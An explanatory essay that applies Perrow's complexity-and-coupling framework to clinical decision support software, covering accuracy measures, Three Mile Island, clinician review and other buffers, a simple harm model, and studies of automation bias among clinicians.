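# Clinical decision support as complex but loosely coupled automation

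## What is clinical decision support, and what did Perrow mean by complexity and coupling?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician an alert, a risk score, a reading of an image or a recommendation about a patient. Hospitals had simple versions long before machine learning became common, and newer ones are now used in radiology, intensive care and ordinary office visits. All of them sometimes give wrong outputs. How much harm follows depends on whether anyone notices the error, how long they have to respond, and what else they can do for the patient.

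Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, studied the same kind of problem in nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised in 1999) he sorted systems by how unexpectedly their parts interact (complexity) and how fast a failure in one part reaches the others (coupling). Decision support seems to fit best in his category of complex but loosely coupled systems. Its inner workings can be hard to follow, but a clinician usually reviews the output, there is usually time to correct a mistake, and other tests and treatments exist. Any of these claims could be false for a particular tool.

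### The tools and their use

The oldest kind of tool is the rule-based alert. A programmer or a hospital committee writes an if-then rule, and the software checks every order against it. For example, if a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, a warning appears. People can read the rule behind an alert if they can find it.

That is rarely true of a risk score. A statistical model takes many entries from the electronic health record (heart rate, blood tests, age, drugs given), weights them according to patterns in past patients, and calculates the chance of some event. The Epic sepsis model, supplied with Epic's health-record software, estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Image readers analyze scans and photographs. One common type searches head CT scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's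 queue. Language-model assistants produce text. For example, a physician can ask what current guidelines recommend for a condition and get a written summary, which may be fluent but wrong. Autonomous diagnostic systems, such as IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease, produce results that staff act on without a clinician first interpreting the same data.

Doctors have taken up some of these much faster than others, with most of the growth in reading and paperwork. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who described their practice, 72% used AI for at least one task, up from 48% in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising research and standards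 of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

Hospitals are different, because a hospital can run a model that few of its doctors think of as AI. By 2024 about seven in ten American hospitals had predictive models in the health record, most often to estimate risks for inpatients. Generative AI was less common, but its use was growing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reported that 31.5% of hospitals had it in the record in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

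Some of this software is legally a medical device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, found that radiology was well represented at the top of the list and that most makers had used a streamlined route for products similar to ones already on sale. Little is known about how these devices affect patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device the FDA had authorised up to December 2025. Thirty-four were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had studies that looked at outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. For the rest, hospitals can usually learn, at most, how often the output is right.

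### Measures of accuracy

"How often it is right" has several meanings, and a tool can do well by one and badly by another. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 hospital patients later develop sepsis, and a tool flags 135 of the 1,000.

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. But a nurse who receives an alarm wants to know how likely the flagged patient is to have the condition or go on to have it. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are real cases. Here it is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alarms are false.

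This is because well patients outnumber sick ones nineteen to one, so a tenth of the well patients is still more people than four fifths of the sick ones. If only 10 patients in 1,000 developed sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall below 8%. A positive predictive value measured on a ward full of very sick people is therefore a poor guide to the value on a ward where sepsis is rare.

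Sensitivity and specificity also depend on where the hospital sets the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more cases but raises more false alarms. To compare models without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three well ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one sick and one well patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the calculation only compares such pairs, it doesn't reflect how common the condition is, and a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare.

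### Interactive complexity

These numbers all describe the output of a single component. Perrow was interested in what happens in the wider system after a component fails.

Perrow started from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all fail, so designers add alarms and backups. Most failures then either stay small or follow a path that somebody foresaw. Perrow called the harmful ones component failure accidents. In a normal accident, or system accident, two or more failures, possibly trivial ones, interact in a way that nobody anticipated and get past the safeguards. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains that "normal" means inescapable for that type of system, and that such accidents may be quite rare. His own estimates support this. According to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a chapter-by-chapter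 summary written for a university course, American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. About a tenth of these described accidents, and perhaps 5% or 10% of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

Interactive complexity makes unforeseen combinations likely. It has little to do with the number of parts. A long assembly line has many parts, but each affects its neighbours in an order that everyone on the floor can see, and Perrow called such a system linear. In a complex system, parts also affect one another outside the expected sequence, often out of sight. Sometimes they are linked only by being close together, as when one explosion disables two unrelated subsystems that stand side by side.

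Often the link is a component that serves several functions. To save fuel, for example, a chemical plant may use a heat exchanger to carry waste heat from one process to another that needs it. If the exchanger fails, both processes go wrong at once, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. Perrow calls such a link a common-mode connection. A related problem can defeat safety checks. In *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, Wong and Pawlicki (2025) give an example from radiotherapy, where a clinic adds a second physicist to check each treatment plan. If the whole clinic is overloaded, both physicists are rushed and can miss the same item, so the second check adds little protection.

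Indirect information makes this worse, because operators of complex systems often can't observe what matters to them and have to infer it. Perrow also lists unfamiliar feedback loops, controls that interfere with one another, processes that nobody fully understands, and specialised staff or materials that are hard to replace as signs of complexity. Complex systems differ from linear ones in degree, and even in accident-prone systems most interactions are linear. The course summary illustrates this with figures of perhaps 90% for accident-prone systems and 99% for others.

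### Tight and loose coupling

Coupling describes how readily a failure spreads. In a tightly coupled system, a failure passes quickly from one part to the next, and people have little time or slack and few alternatives for stopping it. In a loosely coupled system, people can contain a failure by delaying or reordering steps, using spare resources or switching to another method. Perrow listed signs that distinguish the two.

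| Sign | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| Sequence | The order of steps is fixed | The order can change |
| Method | Only one way reaches the goal | Other methods exist |
| Slack | Little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff | Spare resources exist |
| Buffers and backups | Only those that designers built in | Some happen to be at hand |
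| Substitutes | Few, and only those that designers planned | Some happen to be at hand |

A chemical reaction runs at its own pace, and the half-finished product may not survive cooling and reheating. A car maker, by contrast, can contract out a component or switch materials and still produce cars. Universities have both tight and loose coupling. Students have to take the courses in a major in order because each requires the one before, but they can take the general requirements at almost any time.

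The last two rows of the table matter most when something unforeseen happens. People in a tightly coupled system can recover from failures its designers planned for, while people in a loosely coupled system can also improvise. In medicine, a buffer is anything that can stop a wrong output from causing harm or lessen the harm it causes, and some of the best buffers may not appear in any design document.

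Perrow lists scarce substitutes as a sign of complexity, because specialists cannot fill in for one another, and also as a sign of tight coupling. So the two dimensions are not completely independent. He distinguished them even less clearly in his earlier writing. In 1981 he described parts as "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as if the phrases meant the same thing.

### Three Mile Island

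The accident behind Perrow's theory shows both complexity and coupling. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps sending water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut down automatically. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, pressure then rose and a relief valve opened and stuck open, while the control room instruments indicated that it was closed. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), pointed out that the indicator registered only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not what the valve had done. No instrument measured the water over the core, so the staff inferred it from the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was high. Believing the core was covered and afraid of filling the tank completely, they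 cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. Meanwhile, the backup pumps were pushing against valves that had stayed closed since maintenance two days before, and a repair tag hid one of the two warning lights. These events show the complexity, and their speed shows the coupling. Steam generators of this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty for other makers' designs, and the course summary puts all the initial failures within thirteen seconds. Over half the core melted, though the NRC reports no detectable health effects from the small release of radioactivity. The NRC counts worker error among the causes, but Perrow argued that the staff's decisions became errors only in hindsight, because the readings they had pointed the other way.

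Loose coupling also has drawbacks, and the Three Mile Island accident shows one of them. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the cooling water. The plant was running at about 9% of capacity and came to no harm. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo urging a warning to other plants, but it circulated inside the company, which sent it out only after Three Mile Island. Each plant was tightly coupled inside but loosely coupled to the rest of the industry, and "loose coupling muffles warnings", as Perrow put it. The course summary adds that designers of loosely coupled systems often leave out quite obvious safety features, and so use up the advantage they started with.

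### The chart, and where medicine goes on it

Perrow drew the two dimensions as a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight. Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions are complex and tight. Dams are tight but linear, so when part of a dam fails, everyone understands what is happening but may be unable to stop it. Most manufacturing and the post office are linear and loose. Universities and research firms are complex and loose. Their decisions have consequences that nobody planned, but a colleague can cover for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision. Perrow added that universities value unexpected interactions.

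These positions can change. Air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes put more room between aircraft. They are also inexact. National Academies Press' *Why Do Errors Happen?*, the chapter on accidents in the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*, cautions that the assignments are not firm. They rest mostly on Perrow's judgement, although later researchers developed measures of both dimensions for chemical plants.

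The same chapter describes a rival school, high reliability theory. Its supporters looked at aircraft carriers and chemical processing and concluded that good organisation, ample backup and constant learning can prevent accidents. In response, Perrow cited Scott Sagan, who compared both theories with the record of accidents and near misses in America's nuclear defences and judged high reliability theory inadequate. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, and Perrow was not a neutral reporter. But the two schools disagree about whether accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so one can accept either theory and still use the two dimensions to describe a hospital.

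National Academies Press states that Perrow did not classify health care. The version of his chart in his encyclopedia entry has no hospital, clinic or medical device on it, but the entry's text opens with a list of complex and tightly coupled systems that includes hospitals and medical equipment. Later it names hospital procedures, medical equipment and software failures among the risky systems that people were only beginning to recognise.

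Others have tried to fill the gap and reached different conclusions. In anaesthesia the case for tight coupling is strong. Maxwell, DeAnda and Gaba (1987), in *From the Literature*, applied Perrow's scheme to the anaesthetised, paralysed and ventilated patient. If the anaesthetist injects the wrong drug, the effect is immediate. If a lung collapses, oxygen falls and the heart and circulation soon suffer. The Institute of Medicine's chapter concludes from emergency rooms, surgical suites and intensive care units that health care as a whole may count as an accident-prone industry, but these are three of the most hurried places in medicine and so are weak evidence about the rest. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note on the book from the US government's patient-safety website, describes many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled.

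Much of this disagreement comes from what people choose to call the system. An operating room is a system, and so are the surgical department and the hospital that contain it. Perrow stressed this point after 2000, when the many scattered computer failures caused by the date change did not combine into a larger one. He wrote that his theory suits single systems with fixed connections, and that these systems may be only loosely coupled to one another. A hospital's position on the chart therefore does not determine the position of the software inside it. A sepsis score in an intensive care unit and an eye-screening program in a family doctor's office may be equally opaque but leave people very different amounts of time to catch a mistake.

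## Why might a complex diagnostic tool still be loosely coupled?

A program can be hard to understand and still do little harm when it is wrong, as long as people can stop the error before it reaches the patient. Decision support is therefore complex but loosely coupled if its tools are complex in Perrow's sense and the care around them has enough slack to absorb a wrong output. The first condition is easier to establish than the second.

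### Sources of complexity

Unlike an allergy rule, which the doctor can read, a risk score shows only a number. If the number is wrong, the doctor can't tell from it which of the many entries or weights behind it is responsible. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) draws on Perrow to argue that, in general, as AI components grow more complex and take on a broader role, operators understand the system less and normal accidents become more common.

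The software around the model adds to the problem. *Why digital health fails silently* (Jabin, 2026) develops a theory of risk in health information technology from incident reports. Several connected platforms exchange and transform a patient's data, and clinicians often can't check where an entry came from or what happened to it on the way. Staff tend to discover errors indirectly, when data in two systems conflict or a patient's care goes wrong unexpectedly.

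A model may predict a stand-in for what its users want to know. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for allocating care to high-risk patients, whose developers used the cost of past care as a measure of how ill people were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but didn't see that this choice would produce it. Perrow counted indirect information of this kind as a sign of complexity, and such information misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

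The health record also resembles the chemical plant's heat exchanger in that many functions depend on it. A single result for creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, may feed a risk score, a kidney-injury alert and a drug-dose calculator. If a nurse puts the wrong patient's label on the tube, all three will be wrong and will seem to confirm one another. A doctor who is surprised by the score and checks the kidney alert for a second opinion is relying on the same blood sample. Jabin describes incidents with this general pattern, in which a mistake about a patient's identity is made at one step and surfaces much later, in a prescription, a scan or a referral.

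Feedback also complicates these tools. If a patient with early sepsis receives fluids and the risk score falls as blood pressure rises, the patient may be recovering, or the fluids may be hiding an infection that is still spreading. If a model counts an order for blood cultures as a warning sign, a high score partly reflects the suspicion of the doctor who ordered them. When developers retrain the model, patients whom earlier alerts saved appear in the data as people with alarming readings who did well, so the new version may give those readings too little weight.

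This loop can cause harm even when no part is faulty. The evening doctor gives fluids, the score drops with the new readings, and the night doctor sees the falling score and checks on the patient less often. Both doctors acted sensibly, and the score was calculated correctly. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so they give a high AUROC little weight as evidence of safety.

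Tools can also affect one another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Implementation Challenge* applies Perrow's theory to machine learning in health care. As hospitals adopt more tools, their outputs will eventually interact, with effects that nobody can predict, partly because many of the tools are not yet in use. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) apply the theory to AI in general and draw the stronger conclusion that algorithms that interact directly will form tightly coupled systems. Both arguments concern programs that act on other programs. When a tool's output goes only to a doctor's screen, the doctor decides what to do next and can wait, consult others or do something else.

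### The three buffers

Clinician review, time and alternative treatments each match signs on Perrow's list.

| Buffer | Perrow's signs of loose coupling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician review | Backups, some of which happen to be at hand | A doctor examines the patient before acting on an alert |
| Time | The process can wait; the order of steps can change | A nurse repeats a blood test before treatment starts |
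| Alternatives | Other methods, substitutes and spare resources exist | A doctor who doubts the reading of a scan orders a different test |

Clinician review is the least clear sign of loose coupling. A PSNet article on safety issues in medical AI describes the usual assumption that a clinician will interpret the tool's recommendation and take over when it errs. It also gives a reason to doubt it, which is that automation bias may keep clinicians from developing the skill they need to do so. But a formal rule that a doctor must approve each output is a designed backup, and tightly coupled systems have those too. Loosely coupled systems are marked by unplanned help, such as a nurse who thinks a patient looks worse than the score suggests, a pharmacist who asks what the antibiotic is for, or a daughter who mentions an allergy.

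Perrow gave this sort of help more weight in his later work. *Accidents, Normal* contrasts an engineer's view of systems as fixed grids with a sociologist's view of them as webs, in which operators and "even customers" find routes that no engineer planned. He thought researchers had neglected this more hopeful side of systems. Hospitals have many such routes, but people need a spare moment to use them.

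Adding more official checks is a poor substitute. Harrison and Tamuz (2005) used interviews with 342 staff and managers to study how three large teaching hospitals learned from medication errors. Pharmacy managers told them that redundant checks could make people complacent and so lead to errors. A second signature can therefore add less protection than it appears to, and may even make the first signer less careful.

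Time is the easiest buffer for an organisation to create deliberately. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point to air traffic control, where the space between aircraft gives controllers time to correct a mistake. A clinic creates similar time when it rechecks an abnormal result before referring the patient. This extra time reduces efficiency. Harrison and Tamuz found that the gaps between the people who order, dispense and give drugs also waste effort but provide chances to catch a mistake.

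### A wrong score and a wrong dose

An invented case shows how these buffers work together. A man is in hospital two days after an operation. He does not have sepsis, but the steroid he is taking has raised his white cell count, and pain is making his heart beat fast. Both signs are common in sepsis, so the software gives him a high risk score and an alert appears on the nurse's screen.

The nurse walks over, finds him talking normally and treats his pain. In most cases the error would end there. But suppose she is busy and passes the alert to a junior doctor, who orders antibiotics and a large volume of fluid. A pharmacist may notice the steroid and call. If not, the nurse gives the first doses. Over the next day or two the blood cultures show no growth, and the team stops the antibiotics. One or two days of unnecessary antibiotics usually do little damage, but having time to catch the error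 doesn't help with steps that people can't reverse. The first dose could have set off a severe allergic reaction, and extra fluid can be dangerous for someone with a weak heart.

In automated insulin delivery, the output acts directly on the body. A sensor under the skin of a person with diabetes measures glucose every few minutes, and a program uses the reading to adjust an insulin pump. Users usually tell the program about meals, but nobody approves the adjustments in between. If the sensor reads too high while the user is asleep, the pump delivers extra insulin, which keeps working for hours and which nobody can remove. The low-glucose alarm may not help, because it relies on the same sensor.

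Even an automated insulin pump has some slack. Each adjustment is small, so one bad reading matters much less than a sensor that stays wrong for hours. Designers can cap the dose, and a user who wakes up feeling shaky can check with a finger-prick and eat something sugary. But the program adjusts the dose without waiting for the user to do either. Its control rule may also be much easier to understand than a sepsis score. If so, the pump is both more linear and more tightly coupled than the score, which puts it closer to Perrow's dam than to his university.

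Drug pumps in an operating theatre can leave little time to catch a mistake. *To Err is Human* (Institute of Medicine, 2000) describes a real case in which a patient's blood pressure rose midway through heart surgery. The anaesthetist started another of the pumps that a nurse had set up, saw no drips, found a closed clamp and opened it. Just then a second pump sounded an alarm for a blockage, and he turned to fix that. When he came back, the first drug had been running freely into the patient, with no warning from the pump. The team treated the overdose and the patient recovered. No prediction software was involved, but once the clamp was open, the drug went straight into the patient without an order that anyone could question.

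### A simple model of harm

The argument about buffers can be put as a product of three chances:

harm per patient = e × m × r

Here e is the chance the tool errs, m is the chance review misses the error, and r is the chance nobody corrects a missed error in time. Suppose, for illustration, e is 0.10, m is 0.30 and r is 0.20. Among 1,000 patients, the tool errs on 100. Reviewers miss 30 of those errors, and 6 are not corrected in time, so the rate of harm is 0.6%. Without a reviewer, m is 1, so all 100 errors get through, 20 are not corrected in time, and the rate of harm is 2%.

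Only m and r describe coupling. A better model might halve e, and therefore the harm, but 6% of the remaining errors would still reach patients. Removing the reviewer raises that share to 20%, even if the model's accuracy doesn't change. So accuracy figures can't show that a tool is loosely coupled.

Anaesthetists have reasoned this way for decades. In the scheme of Maxwell and colleagues, a simple incident can grow into a critical one and then into an accident unless someone detects and corrects it. The distinction between detection and correction matters because in at least a third of the critical incidents in an earlier study, people had been vigilant but had made some other mental error. A new monitor might therefore lower m and leave r unchanged. *Patient risk in anesthesia* (Paté-Cornell, Murphy and colleagues, 1996) later used probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates the chance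 of an accident from the chances of the events leading up to it, to compare ways of reducing the risk to healthy patients under trained anaesthetists.

The multiplication is correct only if each factor is conditional on those before it. The value of m must come from cases in which the tool was wrong, and r from cases in which the tool was wrong and the reviewer missed the error. Reviewers' overall accuracy can't be used instead. For example, a radiologist who misses 10% of all brain bleeds might use software that also misses 10%. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss 1 bleed in 100. But the bleeds the software misses may be small and faint, and the radiologist may miss half of those. Both would then miss 5 in 100.

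The errors that pass the reviewer are also probably more plausible than the ones the reviewer catches, and they now have a doctor's agreement on record, which gives the next person less reason to look again. The difference in plausibility complicates the comparison between 0.6% and 2%, which assumes that r would stay at 0.20 without the reviewer. The reviewer had been catching 70 errors in every 1,000 patients, and many of these may have been obvious. If later staff would have corrected all but 5% of them, only 3.5 would have caused harm, in addition to the 6 from before. The rate of harm without a reviewer would then be a little under 1%, so the reviewer would be preventing far less harm than the first calculation suggests.

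Kroll and colleagues object more broadly to sums like this, because organisations often multiply several failure rates that they assume to be low, sometimes on the word of a component's manufacturer, and then dismiss the tiny resulting risk. Such figures also tend to assume good maintenance. Better numbers would be hard to collect because, as Wong and Pawlicki point out, people rarely notice that one safeguard failed when a second prevents the accident. A ward where nurses quietly ignore bad alerts may have no record of how often the alerts are bad.

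A single value of e also mixes two kinds of error that people catch in different ways. In the earlier invented table of 1,000 patients, the tool made 105 errors, of which 95 were false alarms and 10 were missed cases of sepsis. A false alarm alerts staff, but a missed case produces no alert, so staff review the patient only if they were already worried. Suppose that staff fail to spot 30% of the false alarms and 80% of the missed cases, and that, of the errors they fail to spot, 10% of the false alarms and 50% of the missed cases go uncorrected. The false alarms then harm about 3 patients and the missed cases harm 4, so missed cases cause more than half of the harm despite being about a tenth of the errors. A tool may therefore be loosely coupled for false alarms but much more tightly coupled for missed cases.

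The formula has limits that better data would not remove. It counts every uncorrected error as harm, though many cause none, and it leaves out harm that begins without an error, such as when the falling score reassured the night doctor. It also describes how far a single mistake spreads, while Perrow's theory was mainly about combinations of failures.

### Hospitals and the choice of unit

If the buffers come from the surrounding care, it matters whether that care is itself loosely coupled, and people who have studied hospitals disagree about this. Harrison and Tamuz concluded that hospitals are interactively complex but that their clinical processes have traditionally been loosely coupled. With medication, for example, one person orders a drug, another dispenses it and a third gives it, so there are chances to catch a mistake, and harm to one patient doesn't usually spread to others. However,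 they also thought that computerised ordering was tightening these links.

By contrast, AHRQ PSNet calls hospitals tightly coupled, and Maxwell and colleagues say the same of the anaesthetised patient. In *Safety and Complexity*, Waring, McDonald and Harrison found that interdependent, tightly coupled relations also determined how a whole operating department worked. They observed the department, in a large teaching hospital in north-west England, for 18 months and interviewed 80 staff.

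Much of this conflict again arises because the sources count different things as the system. *To Err is Human* describes emergency rooms as tightly coupled in its main text, but adds in a note that an emergency patient may move from an ambulance to the emergency room, then to an outpatient clinic and home care, and that this network is loosely coupled. Both descriptions can be true for the same patient, since the emergency room is only one part of the network.

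Whether decision support is tightly or loosely coupled depends on the unit of analysis, which could be the software, one patient's care or the whole hospital. The software by itself is tightly coupled because it always receives data, calculates and displays a score in that order, and a wrong entry produces a wrong score within moments. One patient's care may be quite loosely coupled because it also includes the nurse, the doctor, the repeat test and the other treatments. The hospital as a whole has both kinds of coupling, since a slow outpatient clinic may share a building, a laboratory and a health record with an operating theatre where a delay of seconds matters.

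Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, see a serious weakness in that perspective. Whether a normal accident happened depends on how the analyst defines the system, and an analyst may be able to define the same system so that one did or did not occur. People have the same freedom when they classify a medical tool. A manufacturer can count an attentive doctor with time to think as part of the system, while a critic can count only the tool itself.

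The claim that these tools are loosely coupled makes most sense when applied to one patient's care, from the software's output to the patient's benefit or harm. All three buffers fall within that period. An analyst also has to assess them as they are in a particular place, because a doctor responsible for forty patients at night is a weaker buffer than a doctor with four, even if both use the same software and have the same duty to review its output. However, an analyst who follows one patient at a time will not notice when the same fault is affecting hundreds.

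### Problems of measurement

People who agree on the unit may still disagree about how tightly coupled it is. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objected that Perrow's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear what the theory covers. He also argued that the theory applies to very few accidents and seems to be wrong in some crucial respects.

Writing on patient safety and engineering describes coupling in different ways, which supports the complaint about definitions. For AHRQ PSNet, a process is tightly coupled if people must finish it within a certain time once it has started. The APSF Newsletter (2009), a publication on anaesthesia safety, calls a system tightly coupled if consequences follow closely from actions. Dulac and colleagues emphasise the number and tightness of links between the parts. A sepsis score could be classified differently depending on the definition.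 The first suggests tight coupling, because sepsis can leave only hours for treatment. The second suggests loose coupling, because a doctor has to act on the score before the patient gets any drug. The third suggests tight coupling again, because the score depends on many parts of the health record.

Disagreements like this have affected the main debate about the theory. Supporters of high reliability theory cited aircraft carriers and air traffic control as evidence against Perrow, because they saw both as complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues replied that neither is complex or tightly coupled by Perrow's own definitions. On a carrier in peacetime, for example, crews can delay or divert aircraft. Dulac and colleagues may well be right, but if critics and supporters can't agree on how to classify a system, its safety record can't do much to settle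 the debate.

Some researchers have measured complexity and coupling, which is the best reply to Hopkins. Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* describes an earlier study by Wolf, who modelled oil refineries as networks of processing units and pipes and estimated the number of states each could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. Perrow welcomed this line of work as an effective way to measure both complexity and coupling.

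Sammarco then tried something similar for computer systems. He represented a system's requirements as a diagram in which arrows show which values depend on which others. A simple chain has one independent path from start to finish, while a tangled diagram may have five or more. The number of arrows leaving a point indicates how many things would go wrong if that point failed, and roughly measures Perrow's common-mode connections. Sammarco asked 32 people to operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system, and they found the complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of his fifteen measures correlated with their ratings.

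Sammarco's work is useful evidence that interactive complexity can be more than an impression, though a lighting system is very different from a hospital record. It is less useful for assessing coupling, because he chose three of the thirteen attributes he counted in Perrow's theory, and all three concern complexity. For decision support, complexity is less disputed than loose coupling.

A hospital could measure coupling without a general scale. It could collect outputs that later turned out to be wrong, including missed cases that never produced an alert, and count how many led to the wrong treatment or delayed the right one. This figure estimates m and r together. The hospital could also record how long staff had before someone took an irreversible step. Both measurements would probably differ between an intensive care unit and an outpatient clinic, even if they used the same software.

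## Does clinician review catch the tool's errors?

A clinician who reviews a tool's output can follow a wrong suggestion or ignore a right one. Following wrong suggestions tightens the coupling, because the tool's errors then reach the patient and m, the chance that review misses an error, approaches 1. A doctor who dismisses every alert lets no false alarm through, so the coupling is as loose as possible for false alarms, but the hospital gets no benefit from the tool. Patients may even be worse off than before if nurses check on them less often because they expect an alert. Useful review requires clinicians to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which they can't do by trusting or distrusting the tool in general.

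### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence says otherwise. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors in the suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they thought came from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

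When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. That puts m at about 0.8 for the inexperienced and a little over 0.5 for the very experienced. Both figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary practice, because 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong and no real patient was waiting for a result. The radiologists also never read the images without suggestions, so some of the 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been hard to classify anyway.

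In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked for the cause. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7%. At these rates, the gain from about four cases read with the ordinary model offsets the loss from one read with the biased model.

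Wrong advice from language models has a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting advice from ChatGPT-4o. Those who received unaltered advice scored 84.9%. The others, who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. Half of their cases still came with sound advice, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice the average loss. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, which suggests a larger loss among those who did.

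All these experiments used planted wrong answers. A tool can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of this. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its cases included unusually many AI errors, but the readers had the same images both times, so the missing prompt seems to have reassured them.

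A doctor and a program can also make the same mistake independently, as when both miss a faint brain bleed. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, separated such coincidences from automation bias. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them only in some. When its suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant in such a small study, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

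In those difficult cases, m was over one half. The reason the doctor and the software agree matters to anyone trying to improve review, though not to the patient. If these estimates are right, eliminating automation bias would have removed less than a third of the shared mistakes, and preventing the rest would require better information or more skill.

### Explanations, training and experience

Developers often add explanations so that clinicians can see when a model has gone wrong. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points among clinicians who saw no explanation and by 9.1 points among those who saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, a difference that could easily be chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant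 features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Explanations may not add much to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

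The effect of training is harder to judge. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, and the planted errors still misled them. But Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the errors' effect without eliminating it.

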